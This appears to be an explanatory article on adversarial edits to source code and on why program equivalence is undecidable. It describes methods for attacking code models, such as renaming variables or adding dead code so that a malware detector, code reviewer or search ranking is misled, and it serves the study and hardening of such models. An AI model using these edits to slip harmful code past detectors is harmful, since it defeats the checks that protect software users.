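# Undecidability and the search for adversarial edits to source code

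## Models that read source code and what an attacker may change

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes the text of a program as input and outputs a label, a score or more text. Software companies use code models for tasks such as looking for security holes and writing documentation. An adversarial edit is a change to a program that changes the model's output but not the program's behaviour. It is a known result in the theory of computation that no algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. People who search for adversarial edits often cite this limit as their reason for working from a short list of edits that they believe preserve the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable.

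### What code models do

The tasks are fairly standard. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides benchmark datasets for ten of them. In defect detection, the model reads a function and predicts whether it contains a flaw that someone could use to attack the software, such as a leak of memory or other resources. The dataset for this task holds 27,318 hand-labelled functions from two open-source C projects. In clone detection, the model judges whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In code summarization, it reads a function and writes a comment describing it. Function naming is a similar task. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, trained a model to predict the name of a Java method (a function that belongs to a class) from the method's body. Attack research has often targeted this model and its follow-up, code2seq. The tasks have not changed much since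 then. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) covers defect detection and summarization, together with code repair and code search, where the model finds code to match a query in plain language.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers and sorted code models into three kinds. The oldest are small networks, such as code2vec, that learn one task directly from code. Then came models such as CodeBERT, which train first on large collections of code and then on a particular task, and finally general-purpose language models such as GPT-4.

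A short Python function gives an idea of what all of these receive. It counts the positive numbers in a list.

```python
def count_pos(xs):
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            n += 1
    return n
```

Some models read this as a plain sequence of words and symbols. Others start from its syntax tree, a tree of statements, expressions and names that a parser builds from the text. The function definition is at the top of the tree for `count_pos`, and the assignment to `n`, the loop and the return statement are below it. The loop contains the `if`, the `if` contains a comparison, and the comparison ends in two leaves, `x` and `0`. The code2vec model breaks such a tree into paths from one leaf to another and learns to combine them into a single list of numbers that represents the whole function.

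The names a programmer picks are part of the model's input, although the program would run the same with others. Models rely on them heavily. Lu and colleagues replaced the function and variable names in a Python code-search test with placeholders such as `func` and `arg0`. They scored each model by its mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a search counts as 1 if the right function comes first in the results, one half if it comes second, and one third if it comes third. CodeBERT's score fell from 0.869 to 0.507, and that of RoBERTa, a model for ordinary language, fell from 0.809 to 0.419. Part of the drop is to be expected from the loss of information, since a human reader would also find `arg0` less helpful than `patterns`. Lu and colleagues did not search for misleading names, and an attacker can do more harm by replacing a name with a misleading one than by removing it.

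### Small changes to pictures and to programs

The idea of choosing the worst possible change comes from image recognition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the standard illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a model labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change that no viewer would notice.

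Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such a change should not matter. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from dark to light, so a classifier has no good reason to react to differences that small. It reacts anyway, and the arithmetic is simple for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ pixels by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the weights have average size $m$, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift can be large when there are many pixels, even though each one barely changes.

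Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into an optimisation problem. They fix a set of changes that the attacker may make, in their case every change that moves no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, and look for the worst one:

$$\max_{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the change, and $L$ is the model's loss, which is high when the model's output is far from the right answer. Checking whether a change is within the limit $\varepsilon$ takes one comparison per pixel. As long as $\varepsilon$ is small, the picture still shows a panda after any change within the limit.

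Source code offers no such comfort. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, point out that every change to code is perceptible, and Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, likewise find no counterpart to a change too small for a human to see. Keeping a change small does not keep it harmless either. Consider two edits of `count_pos`. The first gives `n` the name `total`:

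```python
def count_pos(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The second replaces one digit:

```python
def count_pos(xs):
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 1:
            n += 1
    return n
```

The first edit changes three lines but not what the function returns. The second changes a single character and makes the function miscount. On the list `[1, 5]`, the original returns 2 and this version returns 1. Both return 2 on `[5, -2, 7]`, so testing only that list would not reveal the error.

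In *Comparative Language Fuzz Testing*, Spinellis, Karakoidas and Louridas measured how often tiny accidental edits do damage. They made one random change at a time to short programs in ten languages, compiled or syntax-checked the result, ran it and compared its output with the original's. When they replaced one random character in a Python program with a random byte, 17.7% of the edited programs passed the syntax check and 5.4% ran to the end. About 4.4% still gave the original output, and 1.0% ran to the end with the wrong output. This test makes Python look more fragile than it would be against ordinary typing errors, because a random byte is often something that nobody would type. When they instead changed a whole number in the program by one, as in the second edit above, every edited Python program passed the syntax check, 77.7% ran to the end, and 62.2% ran to the end with the wrong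 output.

Still, many changes do not break a program. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) deleted, copied and swapped randomly chosen pieces of 22 programs, and on average 36.8% of the altered versions still passed all of the program's tests. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, a function that sorts the left half of a list and then the right half can sort them in the other order. But, as Schulte and colleagues stress, an altered version that passes the tests may still behave differently from the original. The function with `x > 1` would pass any test suite that contained no number greater than 0 and at most 1.

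So the rule for code has to refer to behaviour. Two programs are functionally equivalent if, on every input, they either give the same output or both fail to halt. A single input on which they differ, such as `[1, 5]`, disproves equivalence, but agreement on many inputs does not by itself prove it. The definition does not cover speed or memory use, so a slow program can be equivalent to a fast one.

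An operation is a type of edit, such as renaming a variable, that is meant to preserve behaviour in every program it applies to. Research papers usually call it a semantics-preserving transformation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues model an operation as a function that takes a syntax tree, plus any extra information it needs (such as the new name), and returns another syntax tree. One of their examples turns `x > 0` into `0 < x`. The definition includes "meant to" because someone still has to establish that the operation does what its designer intended.

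Renaming or adding a single variable can change a model's prediction. Yefet and colleagues gave code2vec a Java method that sorts an array, and the model predicted the name `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. After they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. When they instead kept the original names and added an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, it predicted `escape`.

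### Who looks for these edits

A wrong method name does little harm, but security researchers also consider more serious attacks. Yefet and colleagues suggest that a malicious developer could get harmful code past a malware detector, slip a bug past a model that reviews code, or push a library up the rankings of a code search engine. The method in *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) targets code search by editing a piece of code to look as similar as possible to a chosen query without changing what the code does. Edits found with small models also misled larger and closed-source systems, so an attacker may not need access to the model under attack.

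Much of the work comes from people who test or harden models rather than attack them. Testing a code model normally requires someone to know the right answer for each input, which takes a lot of work. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking a relation between two answers. In an example from Asgari and colleagues, a tester who does not know the sine of $x$ can still check that a sine program gives the same value for $x$ and for $\pi - x$. For a code model, the tester edits a program without changing its behaviour and checks that the model's output stays the same. This matters in everyday use because, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue, a developer exploring unfamiliar code should not get completely different explanations of similar functions.

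The concern still applies beyond the small models studied in the early papers. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents are sensitive to the structure of the surrounding code, and that the ranking of models by robustness can change when the models run inside a different agent.

*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) describes a defence that trains a model to form similar internal representations of equivalent programs. Defences borrowed from image recognition need more adjustment. Randomized smoothing, for instance, combines a model's answers on many randomly altered copies of an input. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) notes that applying this method directly to code often breaks the syntax, so it restricts the random alterations to ones that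 preserve the program's behaviour.

### The attacker's problem

Attackers and testers are trying to solve the same problem. Let $x$ be the original program, $x'$ an edited one, and $L(x')$ the model's loss on the edited program, measured against the answer that was right for $x$. Writing $x' \equiv x$ for functional equivalence, the problem is

$$\max_{x'} L(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \equiv x.$$

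This is the same problem as for images, except that $x'$ must be equivalent to the original program instead of staying within a limit on pixel changes. Any solution that changes the model's output is an adversarial edit. To harden a model, a developer solves the same problem during training and adjusts the model so that even the worst $x'$ gives a low loss. Yefet and colleagues use a stricter version for some of their attacks, in which the model must give a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand.

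Equivalence is the natural constraint on edits, but others are possible. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, refer to a set of valid modifications, and what counts as valid can depend on the task. If the model predicts the types of variables, changing one integer to another doesn't change the right answer, even though the program now computes something else. If the model looks for vulnerabilities, the same edit might create or remove one.

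The formula contains two separate difficulties. The first is determining whether a candidate $x'$ is equivalent to $x$, as the constraint requires. The second is the search. There are infinitely many programs equivalent to `count_pos`, since one can always add another line that has no effect, and only some of them will mislead a given model. The search is still large if the attacker may only rename. Renaming preserves equivalence provided the new names are valid and do not clash with others, but a vocabulary of ten thousand names gives about a hundred million ways to rename just `n` and `x`. Conversely, an attacker with only one candidate has nothing to search but may still be unable to tell whether it is equivalent.

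*STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2021), a paper on misleading code2seq by renaming a variable, gives the usual account of how researchers deal with undecidability. It describes searching the space of all valid changes to source code as "often intractable or even impossible", citing a 1953 paper by Henry Gordon Rice, whose theorem is that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. It adds that restricting the search to predefined operations that keep the program's meaning can reduce the search space.

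"Intractable" and "impossible" seem to describe different difficulties. A search can be intractable simply because there are too many candidates, even if the attacker has a perfect test for equivalence. "Impossible" presumably refers to the constraint that edits preserve behaviour, since that is where Rice's theorem applies. Limiting the attacker to a fixed list of operations makes the search space smaller, which is the only benefit Springer and colleagues mention. It also removes the need to check equivalence, as long as every operation on the list preserves behaviour. Yefet and colleagues chose their operations for this second benefit. They kept to renaming variables and adding dead code, because they considered both safe to apply without analysing the program. They left out reordering independent statements, since guaranteeing that it preserves behaviour would take a deeper analysis.

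## Why no algorithm can check every edit

A perfect checker would take the original and edited versions of a program, always finish, and correctly answer whether the two are functionally equivalent. Attackers who had one would not need a list of approved operations. No such checker can exist, because program equivalence is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gets every case right. The proof is short, but it relies on an older result about programs that run forever.

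### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops running. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. If the program does halt, running it for long enough will show this. But if it is still running after a year, we can't conclude that it will run forever, because it might stop a second later. An algorithm for the halting problem would need some other way to recognise endless runs, and it would have to work for every program and input.

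Suppose that someone has written such an algorithm as a Python function `halts(p, w)`. It takes the text of a program `p` and an input `w`, and it always returns the correct answer, `True` or `False`. Then the following program is easy to write:

```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

The function `contrary` takes the text of a program and uses `halts` to check whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. It then does the opposite, looping forever if `halts` returns `True` and stopping at once if it returns `False`. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if `halts` says it will halt and stops if `halts` says it won't, so `halts` is wrong in both cases. The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so it applies to every candidate for `halts`.

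Strachey (1965) published an even shorter version in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, in which a routine with no input applies the supposed test to itself. He described the result as folklore among programmers and had never seen a proof in print. Alan Turing had once given him one in a railway carriage, but he had forgotten the details. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, later guided a computer program to a proof by suggesting definitions and intermediate steps.

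Researchers usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers*, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects quotations that do. In *The origins of the halting problem*, Lucas (2021) argues that this credit is not quite right. Turing was interested in machines that print the digits of a number such as π forever. He called a machine "circular" if it prints only finitely many digits and "circle-free" otherwise, and he proved that no machine can always tell which kind it has been given. A circle-free machine never halts, but a circular one may also run forever, so Turing's problem is not the halting problem. According to Lucas, Stephen Kleene essentially stated the halting problem in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis named it in print in 1958.

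### An edit that no algorithm can always check

The halting problem carries over to edits with one extra line of code. Take any program `H` and any input `w` for it, and insert a call at the top of `count_pos`:

```python
def count_pos(xs):
    run(H, w)
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            n += 1
    return n
```

Here `run` is an interpreter that executes `H` on `w` in isolation and discards the result, so `H` cannot print anything, alter `xs` or crash the function. Because `H` and `w` are constants written into the program, the call does the same thing whatever list the function receives.

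If `H` halts on `w`, the new line finishes, the remaining lines run as before, and the function returns the same count as the original on every list. If `H` does not halt on `w`, the new line runs forever and the function never returns on any list. Since the original halts on every list, the edited function is equivalent to it exactly when `H` halts on `w`.

Suppose a checker gave the right answer for every edit. To find out whether `H` halts on `w`, someone could write the edited function, which takes only some copying and pasting, and give both versions to the checker without running `H`. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no such checker exists. This kind of argument is called a reduction. It converts every question of one kind into a question of another kind, so a method for answering the second would also answer the first.

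The argument makes the usual theoretical assumption that the computer has unlimited time and memory. It holds even when the original program is simple. A checker built only for `count_pos`, by someone who knows everything about that function, would still get some edits wrong.

The edit can be simple. It keeps every original line and adds a call whose result the function never uses. This call is dead code, which is code that never runs or whose result is never used. The unused variables that Yefet and colleagues added are safe because declaring a variable always finishes. A call may run forever, so adding one preserves behaviour only if the call returns.

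### Rice's theorem

Papers on code models usually cite Rice's theorem, which is more general. *Auto-SPT* (2025), which is about automating semantics-preserving transformations, notes that a perfect clone detector would have to decide equivalence, and it calls such a detector "unrealizable" with a reference to Rice's 1953 paper. In its modern form, the theorem reads:

> Let P be a property of the function that a program computes. If at least one program has P and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has P.

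The function a program computes maps each input to the program's output, and is undefined on inputs where the program never halts. Returning 2 on the list `[1, 5]` is a property of this function, and so is halting on every list. Two functionally equivalent programs either both have such a property or both lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as containing an `if` or using a variable called `n`, which an algorithm can decide by reading the program.

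Behaviour can be defined in more than one way. Harvey Mudd College's *Rice's Theorem* describes a machine by the set of inputs it accepts. By that definition, a machine that rejects every input behaves the same as one that loops forever on every input, so halting on every input is not a behavioural property. Under functional equivalence, the two machines differ because only the first gives an answer.

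P is "non-trivial" if some programs have it and others don't. If every program has P, an algorithm can decide the question by always answering yes, and if no program has P, it can always answer no. By the theorem, no algorithm can decide P in any other case.

The proof uses the inserted call again. Let `loop` be a program that never halts on any input, and suppose that `loop` lacks P. Since P is non-trivial, some program `Q` has it. For any `H` and `w`, write this program:

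```python
def combined(x):
    run(H, w)
    return Q(x)
```

If `H` halts on `w`, `combined` computes the same function as `Q` and therefore has P. If `H` does not halt on `w`, `combined` never halts on any input, so it computes the same function as `loop` and lacks P. An algorithm that decided P could therefore be used to decide whether `H` halts on `w`, which is impossible in general. If `loop` has P instead, choose a `Q` that lacks it, and the same argument works with the answers swapped.

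The result about `count_pos` is the special case in which `Q` is `count_pos` and P is the property of computing the same function as `count_pos`. Harvey Mudd College warns students against overusing Rice's theorem and gives program equivalence as one example, because the theorem is about single programs and equivalence is a relation between two. But an algorithm that decided equivalence for all pairs of programs would also decide it for all pairs that include `count_pos`, and Rice's theorem rules that out. The citation in *Auto-SPT* is therefore justified, though it skips this step.

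Rice proved most of this in his 1951 thesis at Syracuse University. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states the theorem for sets of numbers, where each program lists the members of a set. Rice also proved it differently, first showing that if an algorithm can list all the programs whose sets have some non-trivial property, then the set of all non-negative integers must have that property. An algorithm that decided the property could list both the programs whose sets have it and the programs whose sets lack it. The set of all non-negative integers would then have to both have the property and lack it.

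Rice wrote that there is no general method for learning anything about a set from the program that lists it, but he added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." His theorem rules out only methods that must work for every program, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular edit is harmless.

### How hard equivalence is

An undecidable question can still have a useful partial answer. Running a program will eventually confirm that it halts if it does, but can never confirm that it runs forever. For equivalence, a tester might similarly hope for an algorithm that eventually confirms every equivalent pair but may run forever on the others, or, failing that, one that eventually detects every inequivalent pair.

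Either algorithm would provide a way to list the members of a set. A set is enumerable if some algorithm can list its members one after another, even if the list never ends. The cases in which a program halts on an input are enumerable. In each round, an algorithm can add another pair of program and input, run every pair so far for a few more steps, and list the pairs that halt. The cases in which a program does not halt are not enumerable. If they were, an algorithm could decide whether any program halts on a given input by producing both lists at once and waiting for the pair to appear on one of them, but the halting problem is undecidable.

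The inequivalent pairs are not enumerable either. With the inserted call, the edited `count_pos` differs from the original exactly when `H` runs forever on `w`. An algorithm that listed all inequivalent pairs would therefore let us list all non-halting cases, which no algorithm can do.

Ruling out a list of the equivalent pairs takes a different edit:

```python
def count_pos(xs):
    if halts_within(H, w, len(xs)):
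        return -1
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            n += 1
    return n
```

The function `halts_within` runs `H` on `w` for at most as many steps as the list has items and returns whether `H` halted, so it always finishes. If `H` never halts on `w`, the edited function returns the correct count on every list. If `H` halts after 5,000 steps, the edited function returns -1 on every list of 5,000 items or more, and a tester who tries only shorter lists will see nothing wrong. The edited function is equivalent to the original exactly when `H` never halts on `w`, so a list of all equivalent pairs would again give a list of all non-halting cases.

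*A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* states a stronger form of Rice's theorem, in which every non-trivial property of what programs compute is "either RE-hard or coRE-hard". This means that deciding the property is at least as hard as recognising halting, or at least as hard as recognising non-halting. No algorithm can therefore enumerate at least one of these groups, the programs that have the property or the programs that lack it. For equivalence between arbitrary programs, neither the equivalent pairs nor the inequivalent pairs can be enumerated.

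Logicians measure this kind of difficulty by counting how often the statement of a question switches between "for every" and "there is" before it reaches a condition that an algorithm can check. `H` halts on `w` if there is a number of steps after which `H` has stopped, and an algorithm can check any given number. Questions that need only a "there is" form the class Σ⁰₁. `H` never halts on `w` if, for every number of steps, `H` is still running. Questions that need only a "for every" form the class Π⁰₁.

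Equivalence between arbitrary programs needs both. Two programs $p$ and $q$ are equivalent if and only if

$$\forall x\ \forall s\ \exists t:\quad N(x,s)\ \text{ or }\ S(x,t).$$

Here $N(x,s)$ means that neither program halts on input $x$ within $s$ steps, and $S(x,t)$ means that both halt on $x$ within $t$ steps and give the same output. An algorithm can check either condition by running both programs for the given number of steps. If neither program halts on $x$, then $N(x,s)$ holds for every $s$. If at least one halts, $N(x,s)$ fails once $s$ is large enough, so the statement is true only if both programs halt with the same output. A statement of this form, with "for every" followed by "there is", belongs to the class Π⁰₂.

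Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, proves that equivalence is complete for Π⁰₂. This means that it belongs to the class and that every other question in the class can be converted into a question about equivalence, so nothing in the class is harder. The proof starts from the question whether a program halts on every input, which was already known to be complete. In terms of the running example, it is enough to replace `run(H, w)` with `run(H, xs)`, so that `H` runs on the list that the function receives. The edited function is then equivalent to `count_pos` exactly when `H` halts on every list. (Matos uses a function that always returns 0 in place of `count_pos`.)

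"Complete" has its ordinary meaning here, which allows a conversion to turn a question into any pair of programs. In *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory*, Ianovski, Miller and colleagues (2013) prove that no equivalence relation is complete for Π⁰₂ under a stricter kind of conversion between equivalence relations, which must translate each object separately.

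The classification also means that equivalence would remain undecidable even with an oracle for the halting problem, as El-Korashy points out in *On the Π⁰₂-Completeness of Contextual Equivalence*. Such an oracle is an imaginary device that answers every halting question correctly. With one, a tester could still go through the inputs one by one, ask which of the two programs halt, run those that do and compare their outputs. This would eventually expose any difference, but if the programs were equivalent, the search would go on forever.

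In 1936 Turing asked whether a given machine is circle-free, meaning that for every number $n$ there is a step by which it has printed $n$ digits. This statement has the same form as the one for equivalence. Lucas proves that Turing's question is strictly harder than the halting problem, and the level of difficulty he finds is the same as for equivalence.

Most code that anyone would want to edit is better behaved than this. If both programs are known to halt on every input, the "there is" drops out, and equivalence means that the two programs give the same output on every input. A tester can run both programs on one input after another and will eventually reach any input on which they differ, so the inequivalent pairs are enumerable. Still, no algorithm can confirm equivalence in general. The edit with `halts_within` always produces a function that halts, but no algorithm can list the cases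 in which that function is equivalent to the original.

Matos proves that equivalence is Π⁰₁-complete for the primitive recursive programs, a large class of programs that always halt. Roughly, these are programs in which the number of rounds of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. The original `count_pos` is one of them, since its loop runs once per item.

Matos also notes that Rice's theorem is false for these programs. Whether a program returns 2 on `[1, 5]` is a non-trivial property, but if the program is certain to halt, running it decides the question. Rice's remark that restricting his theorem to primitive recursive functions brings no improvement is consistent with this, because he was writing about the set of all outputs that a program ever produces. Whether that set contains 7 remains undecidable, since a program that has not produced 7 so far might still do so on a later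 input. For programs that always halt, the `halts_within` construction therefore proves that equivalence is undecidable, while the modern form of Rice's theorem does not.

### Requiring a similar running time

Functional equivalence does not depend on speed, so even an edited `count_pos` that takes a year to count three numbers can be equivalent to the original. A tester might also require a similar running time, in the hope that this stricter rule is easier to check.

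Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. It does not directly apply to speed, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. Andrea Asperti extended the theorem to sets in which a program's membership depends only on the function it computes and the rate at which its running time grows with the size of the input. Such a set can contain a fast sorting program and leave out a slow one. Asperti showed that membership in such a set is still undecidable, unless the set contains every program or none.

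If `H` halts on `w`, the inserted call adds the same number of steps whatever list `count_pos` receives, so the edited function's running time still grows in proportion to the length of the list. If `H` does not halt on `w`, the edited function never returns. The edited function therefore computes the same function at a similar rate of growth exactly when `H` halts on `w`, and a checker for this stricter rule would again solve the halting problem.

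A delay of five billion steps is arguably not "similar" in any useful sense, even if it is the same every time. A stricter rule could allow the edited function to take at most twice as long as the original on any list. This helps somewhat, because the tester can stop each run at the limit and reject the edit if the function has not finished, so testing will eventually find every violation.

It is still impossible in general to confirm that an edit obeys the rule. The edit with `halts_within` could simulate one step of `H` for every thousand items in the list and skip the simulation on short lists, which would add very little to the running time. Ianovski and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for programs with a built-in clock that stops them after a number of steps at most proportional to the square of the input's length. Whether two such programs compute the same function is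 undecidable, and complete for Π⁰₁. A time limit bounds each run, but there are infinitely many inputs to try.

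## What undecidability does and does not rule out for an attacker

Exhaustive search for adversarial edits is impractical because there are too many programs to check. Papers on these edits often infer this from the fact that no algorithm can decide equivalence, as Springer and colleagues do, but it doesn't follow, since every program has infinitely many equivalents and the search would never end even with a perfect equivalence checker. Limiting the length makes the search finite, but it is still very long. `count_pos` has 95 characters, counting spaces and line breaks, and there are more than $10^{188}$ texts of that length. Yefet and colleagues call exhaustive search "prohibitively expensive" because the size of the space is exponential.

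Undecidability affects the other half of the attacker's problem, checking that a candidate is equivalent to the original, but even there it rules out less than it might seem to.

### Single pairs

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. For any one pair of programs, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because one algorithm always prints "equivalent", another always prints "not equivalent", and one of them must be right. The hard part is knowing which one, and that requires a proof or a counterexample.

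Software can often prove that two functions are equivalent. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) presents a tool that compares two C functions to catch mistakes by models that translate compiled programs back into source code. The tool finished 90.1% of its checks on a dataset of realistic functions in under a second. It returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent", and the second result can mean either that the functions differ or that they are equivalent but the tool cannot prove it.

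Any tool that never wrongly answers "equivalent" must miss some equivalent pairs of programs. Running it on all pairs in parallel would list the pairs it accepts. If it accepted every equivalent pair, this would be a list of all equivalent pairs, which no algorithm can produce. The tool must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, its developers could add those by hand and have a tool that misses none.

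Deciding whether a single pair of programs is equivalent can also be very hard. In the edit with `halts_within`, let `H` be a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The edited function is then equivalent to `count_pos` exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. An attacker who wanted to use this edit would first have to prove the conjecture, but could use a different edit instead.

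A difference between two programs is easier to confirm than their equivalence, because a single input can demonstrate it. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025), a player receives two programs that are certain to differ and must find an input that reveals the difference. A referee can check the player's answer by running both programs on it under a time limit.

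### A limited number of changes

If an attacker limits how many characters an edit may change, there are finitely many candidates for each starting program. A correct table therefore exists that lists each candidate as equivalent or not. An algorithm can look up the answer in this table, so equivalence is decidable for any one starting program and limit.

The trouble is that no algorithm can produce the table for every program, even if the limit is one character. Consider this version of `count_pos`:

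```python
def count_pos(xs):
    if 0:
        run(H, w)
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            n += 1
    return n
```

Python treats 0 as false, so the call never runs and the function counts as before. Changing `if 0` to `if 1` makes the call run, and the result is equivalent to the version above exactly when `H` halts on `w`. An algorithm that produced the correct table for every program would therefore solve the halting problem. Fixing the starting program doesn't avoid this if the limit can grow and the attacker may also insert characters, because every program is then within some limit.

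For a short function and a very small limit, though, people can fill in the table themselves. An attacker who may replace characters of the original `count_pos` with other printable characters or line breaks has 9,025 ways to replace one character. Most of these would cause syntax errors or leave a name undefined, and a programmer could work through the rest. There are about 40 million ways to replace two characters and 119 billion ways to replace three. Even renaming `n` to `m` takes three replacements, so a limit small enough for a complete table would exclude most of the edits attackers use.

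### Finite computers

The proof that program equivalence is undecidable assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. David, Kroening and Lewis (2014), in *Unrestricted Termination and Non-Termination Arguments for Bit-Vector Programs*, observe that deciding whether a program with a fixed amount of storage terminates is "much easier than Turing's" problem. Such a program has finitely many states, so it must eventually halt or repeat a state, and if it repeats one it will loop forever. A tester can therefore decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every possible input until each halts or repeats a state, then comparing the results.

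In principle, then, equivalence is decidable on any real machine. In practice this may be of no use. One kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$, so a program could run for an absurdly long time before it repeats one. The number of inputs is a problem even for functions that finish at once. A function of two 64-bit integers has

$$2^{64} \times 2^{64} = 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

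possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about $10^{22}$ years, roughly 800 billion times the age of the universe.

A proof can be much shorter than testing every input. For example, four cases are enough to prove that `x ^ y` and `(x | y) - (x & y)` agree on all $2^{128}$ pairs of 64-bit integers. In each binary digit, `x ^ y` has a 1 if exactly one of `x` and `y` does, `x | y` has a 1 if at least one does, and `x & y` has a 1 if both do. Wherever `x & y` has a 1, so does `x | y`, so the subtraction never borrows from the next digit and we can check each digit separately. Each digit has only four cases (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1), and the expressions agree in all of them.

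This approach can be automated for any code that has no loops or recursion and uses fixed-width integers. The question reduces to Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Each 64-bit integer becomes 64 true-or-false variables, and each operation becomes a formula about those variables. A final condition is that the two programs' outputs differ in at least one bit. Any solution is an input on which the programs differ, and if there is no solution, they are equivalent. *Gauntlet* (2020) describes a similar technique for finding compiler bugs, in which a constraint solver compares formulas for a program before and after an optimisation. Loops in languages such as C require extra work, often by hand.

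Solvers handle many such formulas quickly, but no known method is fast on all of them. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard form of satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis lost their support, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The undecidability of equivalence never depended on it. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

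Assuming that programs run on a finite machine can also change which edits preserve behaviour. David and colleagues give the example of a loop that adds 1 to `x` while `x` is positive. With true integers, the loop never ends if `x` starts above 0. With fixed-width machine integers, `x` eventually overflows and becomes negative, and the loop stops. Adding this loop as dead code, on a copy of a positive variable, would therefore preserve a program's behaviour on the machine (after a very long delay for 64-bit integers) but not under the mathematical definition. David and colleagues also give a loop that ends with true integers but can run forever with machine integers. A tester who relies on real computers being finite also has to model their arithmetic.

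### What the theorem implies about models

Rice's theorem also helps attackers. It implies that if a code model is deterministic, always gives an output, and does not give every program the same output, then there are two equivalent programs for which it gives different outputs.

To see why, suppose the model always gave equivalent programs the same output. If some programs receive a particular output, such as the label "vulnerable", and others don't, then receiving it would be a non-trivial property of what a program computes. Running the model would decide this property for every program, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

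The general form of this result is well known. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) states it as "Decidable extensional predicates are constant", where an extensional predicate is a yes-or-no test that treats all programs for the same function alike. The result applies to a code model with two labels, which is a yes-or-no test on programs, though that work is not about code models. If the model uses both labels, its output must depend partly on how a program is written.

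The two equivalent programs that a model treats differently may be of no interest to anyone. For example, if a model rejects texts above a certain length, adding a long comment is enough to change its output. More importantly, the pair need not include the attacker's program. Suppose a model flags only the exact text of `count_pos`. Adding a comment to `count_pos` removes the flag, so the model treats some equivalent programs differently. But an attacker who starts with a sorting program has no adversarial edit, because the model flags no program equivalent to it.

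A slightly longer argument shows how far this protection can go. Let `p` and `q` be any two programs that the model treats differently, and write a third:

```python
def mirror(xs):
    if model(MIRROR_TEXT) == model(P_TEXT):
        return q(xs)
    return p(xs)
```

`P_TEXT` is the text of `p`, and `MIRROR_TEXT` is the text of `mirror` itself, which `mirror` can reconstruct by a standard trick. If the model gives `mirror` the same output as `p`, then `mirror` behaves like `q`, so it is an adversarial edit of `q`. If the model gives them different outputs, `mirror` behaves like `p`, so it is an adversarial edit of `p`. So whenever a model gives two programs different outputs, at least one of them has an adversarial edit.

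Undecidability creates a trade-off for a malware detector. If the detector flags every equivalent version of even one program, then every program it doesn't flag must have an equivalent version that it does flag. A detector can do this by flagging every program that it cannot prove harmless. No edit would get a harmful program past it, but it would also flag some harmless programs. So undecidability does not guarantee that a malicious developer can escape detection.

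The argument does not provide a practical attack either, because `mirror` has to contain a copy of the model. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and writing them out takes far more text than the model can read at once.

### Certifying that no adversarial edit exists

A developer might want to certify that a program has no adversarial edit, meaning that no behaviour-preserving change to the program can alter the model's output. This is undecidable in general, even for very simple models.

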